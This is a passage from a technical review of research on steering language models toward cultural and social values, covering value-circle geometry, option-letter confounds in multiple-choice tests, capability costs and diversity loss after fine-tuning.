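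The correlation can't be compared directly with the entanglement ratio. A correlation measures how closely points follow a line, while the ratio is more like the line's slope. If each country's secular score rose by exactly 0.1 for every point of self-expression, the correlation would be 1 but the slope only 0.1. In general, the slope that best predicts y from x is

slope = r × (spread of y / spread of x)

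With r = 0.474 and equal spreads, a country one point higher in self-expression would be 0.47 points more secular on average. If secular scores were twice as spread out, that country would be 0.95 points more secular on average, and a country one point more secular would average 0.24 points higher in self-expression.

The product of the two slopes equals r², here 0.22, whatever the units. If Llama's ratio were 0.72 in both directions, the product would be 0.52, more than twice as high. By this rough comparison, the axes are more tightly coupled in the model than across countries, but the published ratios combine both directions, so the true product could be lower.

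There is also no single human correlation to match. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the map averages individual scores by country. The usual rotation of the axes, varimax, keeps the two scores nearly uncorrelated across individuals, so a correlation of 0.474 between country averages doesn't mean that a secular person is likely to be self-expressive too. Relationships between values also vary by country. According to *Relations between values vary with economic development*, people in Slovakia who value novelty and independence also tend to value success and power, while in France the correlation is negative.

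We also can't tell from differences between countries what happens when one value changes. The World Values Survey Association describes how the values of whole populations shift over time, and those shifts are closer to what steering does. But prosperity and education may move both kinds of values at once, whereas steering is supposed to change only one.

A better comparison would change one value in people too. Researchers could show half of a group arguments about the role of religion, then give everyone the same dilemmas and score the answers as they do for the models. The differences between the two halves on each axis would give a human ratio, including its sign. A ratio close to 0.7 would make the models' coupling look realistic, while one close to zero would mean the coupling is an error that makes a steered model less like people.

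### Schwartz's circle of values

With two axes, there is only one relationship to test. A theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz covers many more. It arranges basic values in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite each other. Achievement is close to power but far from universalism, which is concern for all people and for nature. Independence of thought and action is opposite conformity. The theory predicts that a person who cares a lot about one value will tend to care about its neighbors too and less about the values across the circle.

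Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, tested whether steering vectors have the same arrangement. They used a version with 20 values, spaced 18 degrees apart. For two values k steps apart, the predicted similarity is

T = cos(18° × k)

The predicted similarity is 0.95 for neighboring values, 0 for values five steps apart and −1 for opposites. The researchers built a vector for each value from questions with two answers, one expressing the value and one neutral. They subtracted the average of all 20 vectors from each one, calculated the cosine similarity of all 190 pairs, and correlated the ranking of these similarities with the prediction.

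The comparison covers two families of methods. The first starts from activations on contrasting texts. CAA and Sparse Activation Steering (SAS) average the differences between these activations and add the result as a fixed vector, while SphericalSteer rotates the activation and ODESteer moves it in small steps. The second family, which includes BiPO, OPT and COLD-Steer, derives its vectors from a training objective that rewards the right output. The table shows each method's correlation with the theory and its gain in accuracy on the target value, in percentage points.

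| Method | Qwen3.5 9B: correlation | Gain | Llama 3.1 8B: correlation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAS | 0.51 | 10.0 | 0.42 | 19.9 |
| CAA | 0.46 | 11.7 | 0.50 | 17.6 |
| SphericalSteer | 0.40 | 9.4 | 0.49 | 17.6 |
| ODESteer | 0.27 | 9.7 | 0.31 | 6.6 |
| BiPO | 0.12 | 8.9 | 0.11 | 6.3 |
| OPT | 0.11 | 9.6 | −0.05 | 6.0 |
| COLD-Steer | 0.03 | 5.5 | −0.04 | 7.5 |

Methods based on activation differences preserve part of the circle's structure, while methods trained on outputs preserve almost none. Abootorabi and colleagues explain that an average of activation differences reflects how the model represents a value, whereas training can produce any direction that gives the right answer. They describe the methods' gains on the target value as similar, which is roughly true for Qwen. On Llama, however, the three methods that best preserve the structure gain more than twice as much as any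 of the others.

Some of the structure may come from the data. About 25,500 examples, most of the total, come from 9,324 arguments that people had labeled with values, often several per argument. Vectors for related values can therefore share some texts. When the researchers favored arguments with a single label, the correlation on Qwen fell from 0.46 to 0.32 for CAA and from 0.51 to 0.31 for SAS. The gap between the two families remained, so shared texts don't fully explain it.

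The structure is also weaker in instruction-tuned models and in small ones. CAA's correlation is only 0.24 in the instruction-tuned version of Qwen and 0.25 in the 0.8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5. Dang and colleagues used small, instruction-tuned models, so their results may understate how well larger base models separate values.

### Predictable and unpredictable side effects

To test whether the structure matters for behavior, Abootorabi and colleagues steered toward each value and measured the change in accuracy on the other 19. They then removed the average effect of each vector and the average change in each tested value, leaving the effect specific to each pair of values. If the theory holds, this effect should fall steadily from neighboring values to opposite ones. On a scale where 1 is a perfectly steady decline, the methods based on activation differences scored 0.33 to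 0.83 on Qwen and 0.43 to 0.99 on Llama. The output-trained methods scored 0.08 to 0.20 on Qwen and below zero on Llama, where they tended to raise accuracy on opposing values more than on related ones.

Steering can still change other values when the score here is good. The changes follow a known pattern, though, so someone who steers toward achievement can expect more emphasis on power. The adjustment also hides any effect that all values share, so a vector that raised all 20 values by ten points would look the same as one with no side effects.

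Bounhar and colleagues' YaPO often beat CAA on cultural knowledge, but it uses the BiPO training objective, so it could have the same unpredictable effects on values as BiPO. YaPO's sparse features may help, but Abootorabi and colleagues did not test it.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce side effects rather than predict them in *Controllable Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Neuron-Level Editing*. When they used an existing vector method to steer Llama 3 8B toward achievement, power and stimulation also rose. They call this value leakage and divide it by the largest increase that steering can produce in the affected value. For example, if steering toward achievement raises power by 10 points and steering toward power raises it by 40, the leakage ratio is 0.25.

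Their alternative, NeVA, changes only a small set of neurons. It trains a linear probe for a value and picks the neurons whose fixed vectors point most strongly along the probe's direction or against it. It then changes each chosen neuron's value m to

m' = m × (1 + sign(m) × sign(s) × β)

where s is positive if the neuron's vector supports the value and negative if it opposes it, and β is the strength. With β = 0.5, a supporting neuron goes from 2 to 3, or from −2 to −1, while an opposing one goes from 2 to 1. Each change pushes the output toward the value, and a neuron at zero stays at zero.

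NeVA steered more strongly toward all ten values tested than the methods it was compared with, and on average it leaked less into other values. The remaining leakage was mostly between related values. However, the leakage measure counts only increases in other values. If steering toward achievement made a model less caring, that change would count as zero leakage, even though it could matter just as much to someone trying to match a culture.

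### Chinese social values in other languages

Side effects can also depend on language. If a vector for honesty works only in Chinese, it may represent Chinese phrases about honesty rather than honesty itself. *Same Values, Different Languages?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with twelve values, including harmony, equality, the rule of law, patriotism and integrity. The Chinese government promotes these twelve as "core socialist values", so they represent an official ideal rather than what surveys find people in China value.

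The researchers took topics from news reports in *People's Daily* and had a DeepSeek model write dilemmas in which one option upholds a value and the other violates it. After checks by trained students, 14,400 dilemmas remained. Translations brought the total to 86,400 in Chinese, English, Japanese, Russian, Arabic and Spanish. The researchers built the vectors by CAA but scaled each one to length 1:

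v = (μ₊ − μ₋) / ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the average activations for options that uphold the value and options that violate it. If the averages differ by (3, 4), the distance between them is 5 and the vector is (0.6, 0.8). Because the vector is scaled to length 1, the study's α of 1 is not comparable with the strengths Dang and colleagues used.

To limit side effects, the method steers only the half of the layers where the two averages are furthest apart. It also adds the vector only when the activation already points slightly in the same direction (cosine similarity above 0.1). The second restriction leaves unrelated text unchanged but skips activations that point the opposite way, where a correction might be most useful.

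The method raised agreement with the approved option by an average of 5.9 points on a 100-point scale across four models and four languages. Effects differed widely between values. In Chinese, Qwen3 8B chose the approved option 15.6 percentage points more often for the rule of law, but its choices on freedom barely changed.

Vectors built from Chinese text also raised scores in all five other languages tested. Xu and colleagues conclude that the languages partly share representations of these values. This is plausible, but the test dilemmas were translated from the same Chinese collection. The approved option was also always labeled A, so a preference for that letter could account for some of the gains.

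The shared direction is also unlikely to be specifically Chinese. The opposing options include nepotism, envy and abuse of power, which few societies approve of. Three of the four models scored above 87 in Chinese before any steering. A vector that separates integrity from deceit may mostly represent the model's idea of good behavior, in which case it should also work in Russian or Spanish.

The published results cover each vector's effect on its own value but not on the other eleven. Schwartz's theory arranges values in a circle, with conflicting values opposite each other, and it predicts a conflict between patriotism and freedom. Xu and colleagues match patriotism with security and conformity, and freedom with self-direction, which is opposite conformity. If their vectors follow this pattern, steering toward patriotism should lower a model's support for freedom, and adding both vectors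 at once would partly cancel their effects.

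## Whether better multiple-choice scores mean changed values

Xu and colleagues' gains could partly reflect a preference for the letter A. The same doubt applies to many other gains from steering, because most come from questions with lettered options. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested for this directly in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*

### Reassigning the letters

Their main test uses NormBank, a collection of social norms in which the same behavior can be taboo, normal or expected depending on the circumstances. Cooking on a boat, for example, is expected of a chef and taboo for an engineer. To build a vector that points from taboo to expected, the researchers did the following:

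1. They put each scenario into a question with the options A for taboo, B for normal and C for expected.
2. They recorded the activation of the last token before the answer.
3. They subtracted the average for taboo scenarios from the average for expected ones.

By that last token, the model has read the options and is about to write a letter. The right answer is C whenever the behavior in the scenario is expected, so the vector can contain "answer C" as well as "this behavior is expected". As long as C means expected, we can't tell the two apart from test results.

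The researchers therefore kept the vector fixed and reassigned the letters, a test they call cross-encoding evaluation. Suppose A now stands for expected, B for taboo and C for normal. A vector that encodes the meaning should raise the score of A relative to B. A vector that encodes the letters should still raise C relative to A, although C now means normal. If steering raises the score of C by 2, lowers that of A by 1 and leaves B unchanged, the shift along the old letters is 2 − (−1) = 3, and the shift in meaning is −1 − 0 = −1. In this example, a vector meant to make the model call a behavior expected would make it more likely to call the behavior normal.

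The table shows the shifts that remained after Gao and colleagues subtracted the effect of random vectors of the same length. The shifts are averaged over four models, each with seven to nine billion weights, and three vectors (taboo to normal, taboo to expected, and normal to expected).

| What A, B and C stand for | Shift along the old letters | Shift in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
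| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

The scores are logarithms of probabilities, so a shift of 3.00 multiplies the odds of one letter over another by about 20. In the second row, steering still multiplies the odds of the old letters by about that much, but it slightly lowers the odds of the intended meaning.

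The vectors may still contain something about norms despite the negative numbers. When every label has a new letter, the effect of the old letters works against the effect of the meaning. In the last three rows, one label keeps its letter and the other two swap. If the two effects add, this interference should roughly cancel over the three vectors. Those rows average 3.63 for the letters and 0.92 for the meaning, and the sum of 4.55 is close to the original 4.63. By this rough estimate, about four fifths of the original gain came from the letters.

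The researchers also shuffled the lines the options appeared on and replaced A, B and C with X, Y and Z or with 1, 2 and 3. In all four models, the effect depended more on an option's identifier than on its line. It also carried over from C to Z and to 3, though more weakly. In Mistral 7B, the shift fell from 4.7 with the original letters to 1.0 with X, Y and Z and 0.3 with numbers.

To find which part of the vector affects the answer letters, the researchers computed, for each training prompt, the direction in which a small change to the activation most favors one letter over another. These directions lie mostly within a space of 4 to 16 dimensions, out of several thousand. The part of the vector inside that space has only 15.4% of the vector's squared norm (the sum of its squared entries) but keeps 96.3% of its effect on the old letters, while the rest keeps 1.0%. Removing the letter part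 also doesn't leave a vector that works for norms. The remainder shifted the probabilities toward the intended meaning by only 0.006, compared with 0.018 for the full vector.

### Where the meaning wins

Without steering, the models answered only 47–51% of the questions correctly, compared with 33% for guessing. A model that can't reliably identify taboo behaviors may not have a clear direction for them. But the letters also had the larger effect, 1.46 compared with about 1.03, on the 309 pairs of scenarios that models answered correctly under all six arrangements.

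The result also depends on the model and the task. In the larger test with shuffled lines and other identifiers, steering shifted Qwen 2.5 7B's answers more according to meaning than according to letter. On Social Chemistry 101, a collection of everyday actions labeled bad, ok or good, meaning had the larger effect under all five new arrangements. When A stood for good, B for bad and C for ok, for example, steering shifted the probabilities by 0.112 toward the intended meaning and by 0.025 toward the old letters.

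The choice of layer may explain part of this reversal. For Social Chemistry 101, the researchers steered three of the four models about halfway through the network, while their main NormBank test used layers about three quarters of the way through. When they tried different depths on NormBank, the meaning had a larger effect than the letters at the halfway point but a smaller one in later layers. Another difference is that NormBank compares the same behavior in two contexts, while Social Chemistry 101 compares different actions, so the vector can capture more besides the answer.

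An easy partial remedy is to build the vector under all six arrangements and average the results. This reduced letter-following in every model, and in all but Mistral the answer's meaning then had a larger effect than its letter. The gain under the original lettering fell from 4.62 to 1.26, but the gain when the models answered with the words "taboo", "normal" or "expected" rose from 2.85 to 3.91.

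Neither version made the models better at distinguishing the chef from the engineer, and both slightly lowered the share of pairs in which the model ranked the two contexts correctly, compared with random vectors. Both versions push the model toward rating every behavior as "expected", no matter who does it. Countries' norms differ on some behaviors and not on others, so a uniform push would reproduce them poorly.

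### Which cultural results are exposed

NormBank's labels describe social norms, not countries, and Gao and colleagues did not test any of the cultural vectors. They cite Dang and colleagues among the work that raises their question, but that study's vectors are less likely than most to follow option letters instead of values. The texts used to build them contain no option letters, so the vectors can't have learned which letter goes with which value. Dang and colleagues also steered layers in the first half or around the middle of each model, where letter-following was weak on NormBank.

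Dang and colleagues also assigned the letters at random in the test, but this doesn't completely remove the effect of a letter preference. Suppose a model gives the secular option a probability of 90%. A push toward "A" that raises this to 98.5% when the secular option is A would lower it to 55% when it is B. The average would be 77%, so the model would seem to have become less secular. But a push toward "B" would have the same effect, so a letter preference can't explain why a positive and a negative α moved the models in opposite directions.

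Veselovsky and colleagues avoided the problem in another way. They removed the option numbers from their steering prompts and told the model to state its choice in full, so there was no label for the vector to make more likely. They kept the options in one order after finding that swapping them made a negligible difference. Their vectors also changed the model's recipes and descriptions of dances, which have no answer options.

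A preference for one letter could most easily explain Xu and colleagues' results, since the approved option was always A. The multiple-choice results for YaPO, which trains a vector on sparse features, are harder to judge because Bounhar and colleagues do not describe how they assigned letters to the countries' answers. A vector could raise accuracy by favoring one letter if the Moroccan answer often had that letter, but not if the letters were random. The vectors built for multiple choice changed MMLU scores by less than one point, which counts against a strong letter preference because MMLU's right answers are spread across all four letters.

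Adapters trained on lettered answers could learn the same shortcut. Showing each training question with its options in four orders, as Kotalawala and Jayatilleke do, is a simple protection.

### From choosing to writing

Even if a steering vector tracks what the options mean, it may change only which one the model picks. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) points out that in real use, steering has to hold across a whole response, not just one answer token. Dang and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may miss damage to open-ended writing.

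The evidence from other behaviors is mixed. Gao and colleagues tested published CAA vectors for two Llama 2 models on two-option questions and on written answers, which three AI judges scored from 0 to 10. The vector for hallucination increased it on both tests. The vector for refusal had a large effect on the two-option questions but none on the written answers (a change of −0.13), even at twice the strength. The vector for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, raised the written score by 1.11 but did not increase sycophancy on the two-option questions.

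A bias toward one answer letter can't explain the refusal result, because swapping A and B left the vector's effect almost unchanged. Choosing a multiple-choice answer that refuses and refusing a real request seem to be partly separate behaviors.

In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) found a similar split in four models with seven or eight billion weights. Raj used two-option questions to choose each vector's layer and strength. In written answers, sycophancy rose when Raj added its vector and fell when Raj subtracted it. Refusal fell with subtraction but didn't rise with addition, and hallucination increased slightly in both cases. Some steered answers from Llama 3.1 never ended, which a test with one-letter answers can't detect.

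Bounhar and colleagues provide the clearest comparison for culture. They gave Gemma 2 2B both lettered and open-ended questions about everyday customs, and an AI judge scored the written answers out of 10. When the question named the country, the averages for Brazil, Mozambique and Portugal were:

| Method | Multiple choice | Written answers |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 26.2% | 5.79 |
| CAA (dense, averaged) | 42.8% | 2.64 |
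| SAS (sparse, averaged) | 39.0% | 5.82 |
| BiPO (dense, trained) | 31.2% | 6.15 |
| YaPO (sparse, trained) | 44.0% | 5.92 |

CAA is almost the best method on multiple choice but by far the worst on written answers. It also lowered the written score in all fifteen cultural contexts when tested on a mix of questions with and without the country's name. On the same mix, BiPO was the only method that raised the written score in all fifteen, though it had the smallest average multiple-choice gain of the four. YaPO raised the written score in twelve, all except the three English-speaking countries.

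Bounhar and colleagues think CAA lowers written scores because its coarse averaging suppresses variation and local detail in long texts. But SAS also averages, and it left the Portuguese score unchanged, so averaging can't be the whole reason. Steering strength probably matters too, since CAA is sensitive to it, while BiPO and YaPO learn a suitable strength during training. Yet on Gemma 2 9B, where the researchers tuned the strength for CAA and SAS, the written score for Arabic still fell from 5.22 to 3.76 with CAA and rose to 5.94 with SAS.

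The length of the answer may be another reason. A multiple-choice question needs only one good token. In a long answer, the vector acts on every token and the model has to continue from any odd word it produces, so a disturbance too small to change the chosen letter could still ruin a paragraph.

The two columns may not describe the same vectors, either. The dataset has separate parts for multiple choice and writing, and the researchers refer to "MCQ steering vectors" in their MMLU test, which suggests that they built separate ones for the written answers. If so, the table compares how well each method works on two tasks, but it doesn't show that a vector that steers the model to the right Brazilian answer also makes its writing about Brazil worse.

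### What the judge measures

Only three of the ten points in the written score are for cultural appropriateness. The judge gives up to two for language, three for factual accuracy and two for content. A fluent, accurate and complete answer with little local detail could get 2 + 3 + 1 + 2 = 8, while garbled text loses points in every category. CAA's fall to 2.64 is too large to come from the cultural points alone, so worse writing or more errors must account for most of it. YaPO's gain of 0.13 in Portuguese is so small that slightly better grammar could explain it.

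The judge also compares each answer with a reference that Gemini wrote, and Bounhar and colleagues report no check against human ratings.

AI judges can be accurate. In Gao and colleagues' study, two people and an adjudicator scored 180 of the answers without knowing which were steered, and their scores had a 0.93 correlation with the AI judges' scores. But most English speakers can recognize a refusal or flattery, whereas researchers would need Moroccan readers to run the same check on an AI judge of Moroccan mealtimes or mourning customs.

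## What the methods cost in capability, diversity and fit to other cultures

CAA, which badly damaged Gemma 2 2B's written answers, hardly affected its score on the general-knowledge test MMLU. Bounhar and colleagues ran the test with the vectors they had built for multiple-choice questions. The unsteered model scored 57.58%, and the averages with steering were:

| Vectors for | CAA | SAS | BiPO | YaPO |
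|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish-speaking countries | 56.98% | 57.03% | 57.56% | 57.14% |
| Arabic-speaking countries | 57.14% | 57.10% | 57.62% | 57.10% |

The lowest MMLU score for any single country was 56.84%. CAA, SAS and YaPO scored slightly below the unsteered model for every country, so they probably do some harm, but half a point is only about 70 of the 14,000 questions.

Dang and colleagues found larger losses. They used 1,000 questions from Global-MMLU, a version of MMLU that separates culturally sensitive questions from the others. The table shows accuracy averaged over their four target countries. For the last row, they built the vector from texts that began with the long prompt.

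| Setting | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 4B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 58.5% | 73.4% | 60.8% |
| Short prompt | 58.7% | 71.8% | 59.3% |
| Long prompt | 59.8% | 71.9% | 56.2% |
| Vector | 56.1% | 70.7% | 56.4% |
| Long prompt and vector | 57.5% | 70.0% | 53.6% |
| Long prompt and prompt-based vector | 56.7% | 70.4% | 53.0% |

Gemma loses 7.8 points in the worst setting, but much of this comes from the prompt. The long prompt alone lowers its score by 4.6 points, and the vector alone lowers it by 4.4. A model told to answer as an ordinary person from India may well do worse on exam questions. The prompt alone lowers Qwen's score by 1.5 points, compared with 3.4 in the worst setting, and slightly raises Llama's.

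Some of these differences could be chance. With n questions and an accuracy of p, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

which is about 1.5 points for p = 0.6 and n = 1,000. Comparing two settings on the same questions is usually more precise than comparing them on different ones. If steering changed whether the answer was right on a fifth of the questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.4 points. Gemma's loss is far too large to be chance and Qwen's is probably real, but Llama's changes are hard to tell from noise.

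A model that moves further doesn't necessarily lose more. With the long prompt and vector, Qwen moved 2.6 units closer to the target countries on the Inglehart-Welzel map and lost 3.4 points, while Gemma moved only 1.8 units closer and lost 7.2 points. The published scores also combine all kinds of questions. If most of the loss is on questions about American law or history, it may come from steering away from the United States rather than from a general decline in capability.

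Xu and colleagues ran three MMLU tasks with their steering vectors for official Chinese values and report that the model largely kept its general abilities. They also restrict when the vector is added, which should help protect answers to unrelated questions.

### Choosing a strength within a budget

A stronger vector usually changes behavior more, but only up to a point. The effect of Dang and colleagues' vectors leveled off at a certain steering strength α, while the models' perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, kept rising beyond it. Increasing α further would have reduced capability for almost no benefit.

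Raj turned this trade-off into a rule for choosing α:

1. Build a CAA vector for a behavior, such as refusal, and find the layer where it changes two-option answers most.
2. Try strengths from −2 to 2, and measure accuracy on MMLU and on tests of science (ARC-Challenge) and common sense (HellaSwag).
3. For each test, compute a 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy, and note its lower end.
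4. Reject the strength if any of the three lower ends is below −ε, where ε is a budget of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points.
5. Among the remaining strengths, choose the one that changes the behavior most, and check it on new questions.

If a vector lowers MMLU by 0.5 points and the interval for the change runs from −1.8 to 0.8, the vector fails the 1-point limit because the loss could be as large as 1.8 points, but it can pass the 3-point limit.

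Raj applied the rule to 56 cases, one for each combination of four models, seven behaviors and two steering directions. With the 1-point budget, no strength was acceptable in 32 cases. In the other 24, the chosen vector nearly always changed the behavior on new questions, but it stayed within the budget on those questions in only nine. With the 3-point budget, the rule gave an acceptable strength in 55 cases, and in 40 of them the vector both changed the behavior and stayed within the budget on new questions. Raising the budget to 5 points added only three more such cases.

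The 1-point result probably overstates the harm from steering. Suppose a vector changes whether the model is right on 5% of 1,500 questions, and half of those changes are improvements. Overall accuracy stays the same, but the confidence interval is about ±1.1 points, so the vector fails the 1-point limit. Raj also points out that a limit this strict is sensitive to sampling error.

A vector can also pass all three tests and still damage other abilities, which is a more serious problem. Raj took the vectors chosen with the 3-point budget and tested them on 64 problems from GSM8K, grade-school math problems that the model solves in writing. Accuracy fell by an average of 10.2 points, though with so few problems the drop was statistically clear in only 14 of the 56 cases. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by an average of 6.6%.

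To compare strengths across layers and models, Raj divided the length of the added vector by the typical length of an activation:

η = ‖αv‖ / average ‖h‖

For example, if v has length 5, α is 2 and activations have an average length of 100, η is 0.1. Higher η went with larger losses in text prediction (rank correlation 0.82) and, less consistently, in math (0.57).

None of the seven behaviors in Raj's study is cultural, so the ten-point loss may not apply to a vector for Morocco. But given that loss, the small MMLU changes in Bounhar and colleagues' tests don't rule out a larger loss in written reasoning. Combining the long prompt with the vector on Gemma would exceed even the 5-point budget.

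### Better alignment with less diversity

A model can also pay for a better cultural fit by giving different people the same answer. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, measured this in six open models with four to nine billion weights, before and after fine-tuning on WVS answers. They start from the similarity between two answers a and b to a question with n ordered options:

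S = 1 − |a − b| / (n − 1)

If the options have no order, S is 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise. Alignment is the average S between the model's answer for a persona and the answer of the real person it describes. Diversity is the average of 1 − S between the model's answers for two personas from different countries. Both are on a scale of 0 to 100.

Suppose a Jordanian answers 3 on a four-point question, a Uruguayan answers 1, and the model answers 2 for both. Each model answer has a similarity of 0.67 to the person's answer, so alignment is 67. The people's answers have a diversity of 67, but the model's have a diversity of 0.

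The test used 31 questions on topics such as trust, religion and politics, and 80 people from each of 14 countries. The prompts gave each person's country, region, sex, age, class, education and marital status. For training, the researchers used answers from 20 people per country, about 24,000 examples in all. They trained a second version without the American and Australian answers.

Fine-tuning raised alignment in every model, by 1.7 to 11.9 points. The table shows how diversity and the average number of different options a model chose per question changed.

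| Model | Diversity: before | After | After, without US and Australia | Options used: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 17.5 | 5.7 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 21.6 | 10.0 | 10.6 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5 | 3.9 | 5.2 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 31.2 | 5.1 | 3.4 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 21.3 | 10.0 | 7.2 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 26.9 | 5.7 | 5.0 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
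| People | 37.9 | – | – | 3.6 | – |

The models were already less diverse than people, and fine-tuning removed more than half of their diversity. Zhang and colleagues explain that the models tend to choose the majority's answer. People chose the most common answer 50% of the time. Five of the six fine-tuned models chose it 52–58% of the time, up from about 40% before fine-tuning.

The researchers always took the models' most likely answer, which may exaggerate the loss of diversity. Suppose 60% of Jordanians and 55% of Uruguayans choose option A. A model with both percentages right would still answer A for both countries, and its diversity would be 0. Some of the original diversity may also have come from stereotypes about the personas rather than accurate knowledge. Even so, the most common answer to a question about attending religious services should differ between Nigeria and China, so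 a good model would keep some diversity. Comparing the models' full probabilities with the survey would show how much diversity they really lost.

Majority answers also can't explain every case. When asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 54% of people said "somewhat", but nearly all the fine-tuned models answered "not very much" for everyone. Zhang and colleagues say the models fell back on an option close to most human answers. By their own measure, though, an option that more than half of people choose always has the best average alignment, so "somewhat" would have scored higher. The training data may explain the result better, because the researchers selected it for varied answers, so it need not match the population.

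To look for a cause inside the models, Zhang and colleagues recorded the 100 most active feed-forward neurons in each layer for every question and pooled them. In most settings, less than 10% of the original pool remained after fine-tuning. There were less than half as many newly active neurons as neurons in the original pool in most models, and about a quarter as many in Qwen 2.5. They link this to a known tendency of training to find solutions with few independent directions. On this view, the fine-tuned model has too little room for the differences between cultures, and the rarer ones disappear.

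The evidence for that explanation is indirect. Counting neurons doesn't give the number of independent directions, because a hundred neurons that always rise and fall together represent only one direction. The study also has no control model fine-tuned on something unrelated to culture, so the smaller pool might result from any training on short answers. Zhang and colleagues do not present the analysis as causal proof.

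Training also lowered alignment for some people, even though it raised the average. For the Nigerian group that the models matched worst, full training lowered alignment in three of the six models, including a fall from 51.5 to 37.6 in Qwen 2.5. Training without the American and Australian answers lowered it in all six. This group is an extreme case, because the researchers picked it for its low scores.

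These findings all concern one model trained on 14 countries at once. Separate adapters could preserve the differences between countries even if each adapter gave everyone in its country the same answer. A measure that compares only personas from different countries would miss this loss of variety within a country. The study also does not cover steering, which produced slightly more varied stories than prompting did in Veselovsky and colleagues' tests.

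### Which countries gain and lose

Czolgowski and Iyasele tested directly whether improving a model's fit for one country worsens it for another. They used a single WVS question, how important God is in one's life, with answers from 1 to 10. They divided people in China, Slovakia and the United States into 63 groups by sex, age and education, and had each model answer 100 times for each group. Slovakia stood in for Poland, which did not take part in that round of the survey. The misfit is

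W = (1/9) × Σ |F_human(k) − F_model(k)|, for k from 1 to 9

where F(k) is the share of answers at k or below. If half of a group answers 1, the other half answers 10 and the model always answers 5, each difference is 0.5, and so is W. Unlike distance on the Inglehart-Welzel map, this measure takes disagreement within a group into account.

Before training, Qwen3 4B had its largest misfit in China, the country where Alibaba built it (0.436, compared with 0.348 for the United States and 0.286 for Slovakia). The Polish model Bielik 11B had its largest misfit in the United States (0.288). For each model, the researchers took the five groups with the clearest misfit, all Chinese for Qwen and all American for Bielik. They trained a rank-16 adapter on those groups' most common answers to other survey questions, none about religion. The table shows the average change in misfit, so negative numbers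 are improvements.

| Groups | Bielik: change | Groups improved | Qwen: change | Groups improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The five targets | −0.058 | 5 of 5 | +0.082 | 1 of 5 |
| Other American groups | +0.008 | 6 of 12 | −0.047 | 15 of 17 |
| Slovak groups | −0.032 | 20 of 23 | −0.001 | 9 of 23 |
| Other Chinese groups | +0.077 | 3 of 23 | +0.085 | 2 of 18 |

Bielik's adapter improved the fit for the American groups it targeted and also for Slovaks, whose answers are similar to theirs. It worsened the fit for 20 of the 23 Chinese groups. Afterward, the five groups with the worst fit were all older Chinese people, and the largest misfit rose from 0.365 to 0.439. Czolgowski and Iyasele conclude that fine-tuning moves bias from some groups to others without removing it.

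In their figures, Bielik's average misfit over all 63 groups rose slightly, from about 0.23 to 0.24, though the increase outside the target groups is not statistically significant. But the three countries became more equal. China's average misfit rose from 0.17 to 0.25, while Slovakia's fell from 0.25 to 0.22 and that of the United States from 0.29 to 0.28. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether one cares more about the gap between countries or about the worst-served group.

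The fit to Chinese respondents got worse in both experiments, even when the training answers came from Chinese people. The paper describes Qwen's adapter as an attempt to push answers toward lower, more secular values, but the example it plots shows Qwen's answers moving up the scale, as Bielik's did. Higher numbers match American responses better and Chinese responses worse, since 52% of Chinese respondents answered 1. The adapters may therefore have learned to choose higher numbers in general, rather than anything about the groups they trained on.

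Czolgowski and Iyasele think an adapter can't tell which personas need the correction. Training could in principle teach it to, but Bielik's training data contained only American personas, so nothing penalized changes to Chinese answers. The researchers propose adding such a penalty. Loading the adapter only for American users would also avoid changing the Chinese groups' answers, but the adapter worsened the fit for half of the other American groups.

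They suggest that size helps explain why the adapter worked on Bielik, with 11 billion weights, and failed on Qwen, with four billion. They also acknowledge that the models differ in other ways. Qwen's target groups started with a misfit of 0.53 to 0.64, compared with 0.32 to 0.37 for Bielik's. Qwen also had fewer training examples, and the two adapters trained on different countries. Isolating the effect of size would require training several sizes of the same model on the same groups.

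### Longer tasks and larger models

Most capability figures for cultural steering come from questions with one-letter answers. Dang and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may also miss damage to instruction following and multi-step reasoning. Raj's 64 math problems come closest to a test of reasoning, and they show the largest loss.

Steering could reduce accuracy more on long reasoning than on short answers because small errors accumulate. Suppose a solution takes 100 steps and any mistake ruins it. If each step is right 99.9% of the time, about 90% of solutions are correct. If steering lowers this to 99.5%, about 61% are. A 0.4-point drop in accuracy on MMLU would be barely noticeable.

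Instruction following needs a separate test as well. Cultural training can disrupt the format of an answer, as it did with the etiquette-trained adapters that often failed to give an option letter on MMLU. A simple test would give a model instructions that software can check, such as a word limit or a required language, and compare how often it follows them with and without the vector or adapter.

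The capability results from Bounhar and colleagues, Dang and colleagues, and Raj also all come from small models, with two to eight billion weights. Some evidence suggests larger models respond differently. Xu and colleagues' vectors raised agreement with the approved option by an average of 5.3 points in Qwen3 8B but only 1.3 in Qwen 2.5 32B, although both models started at around 90 out of 100. A stronger vector might move the larger model further, but Raj's results suggest it would also do more damage. Applying Raj's rule to models of that size would show whether they have more or less room for steering.
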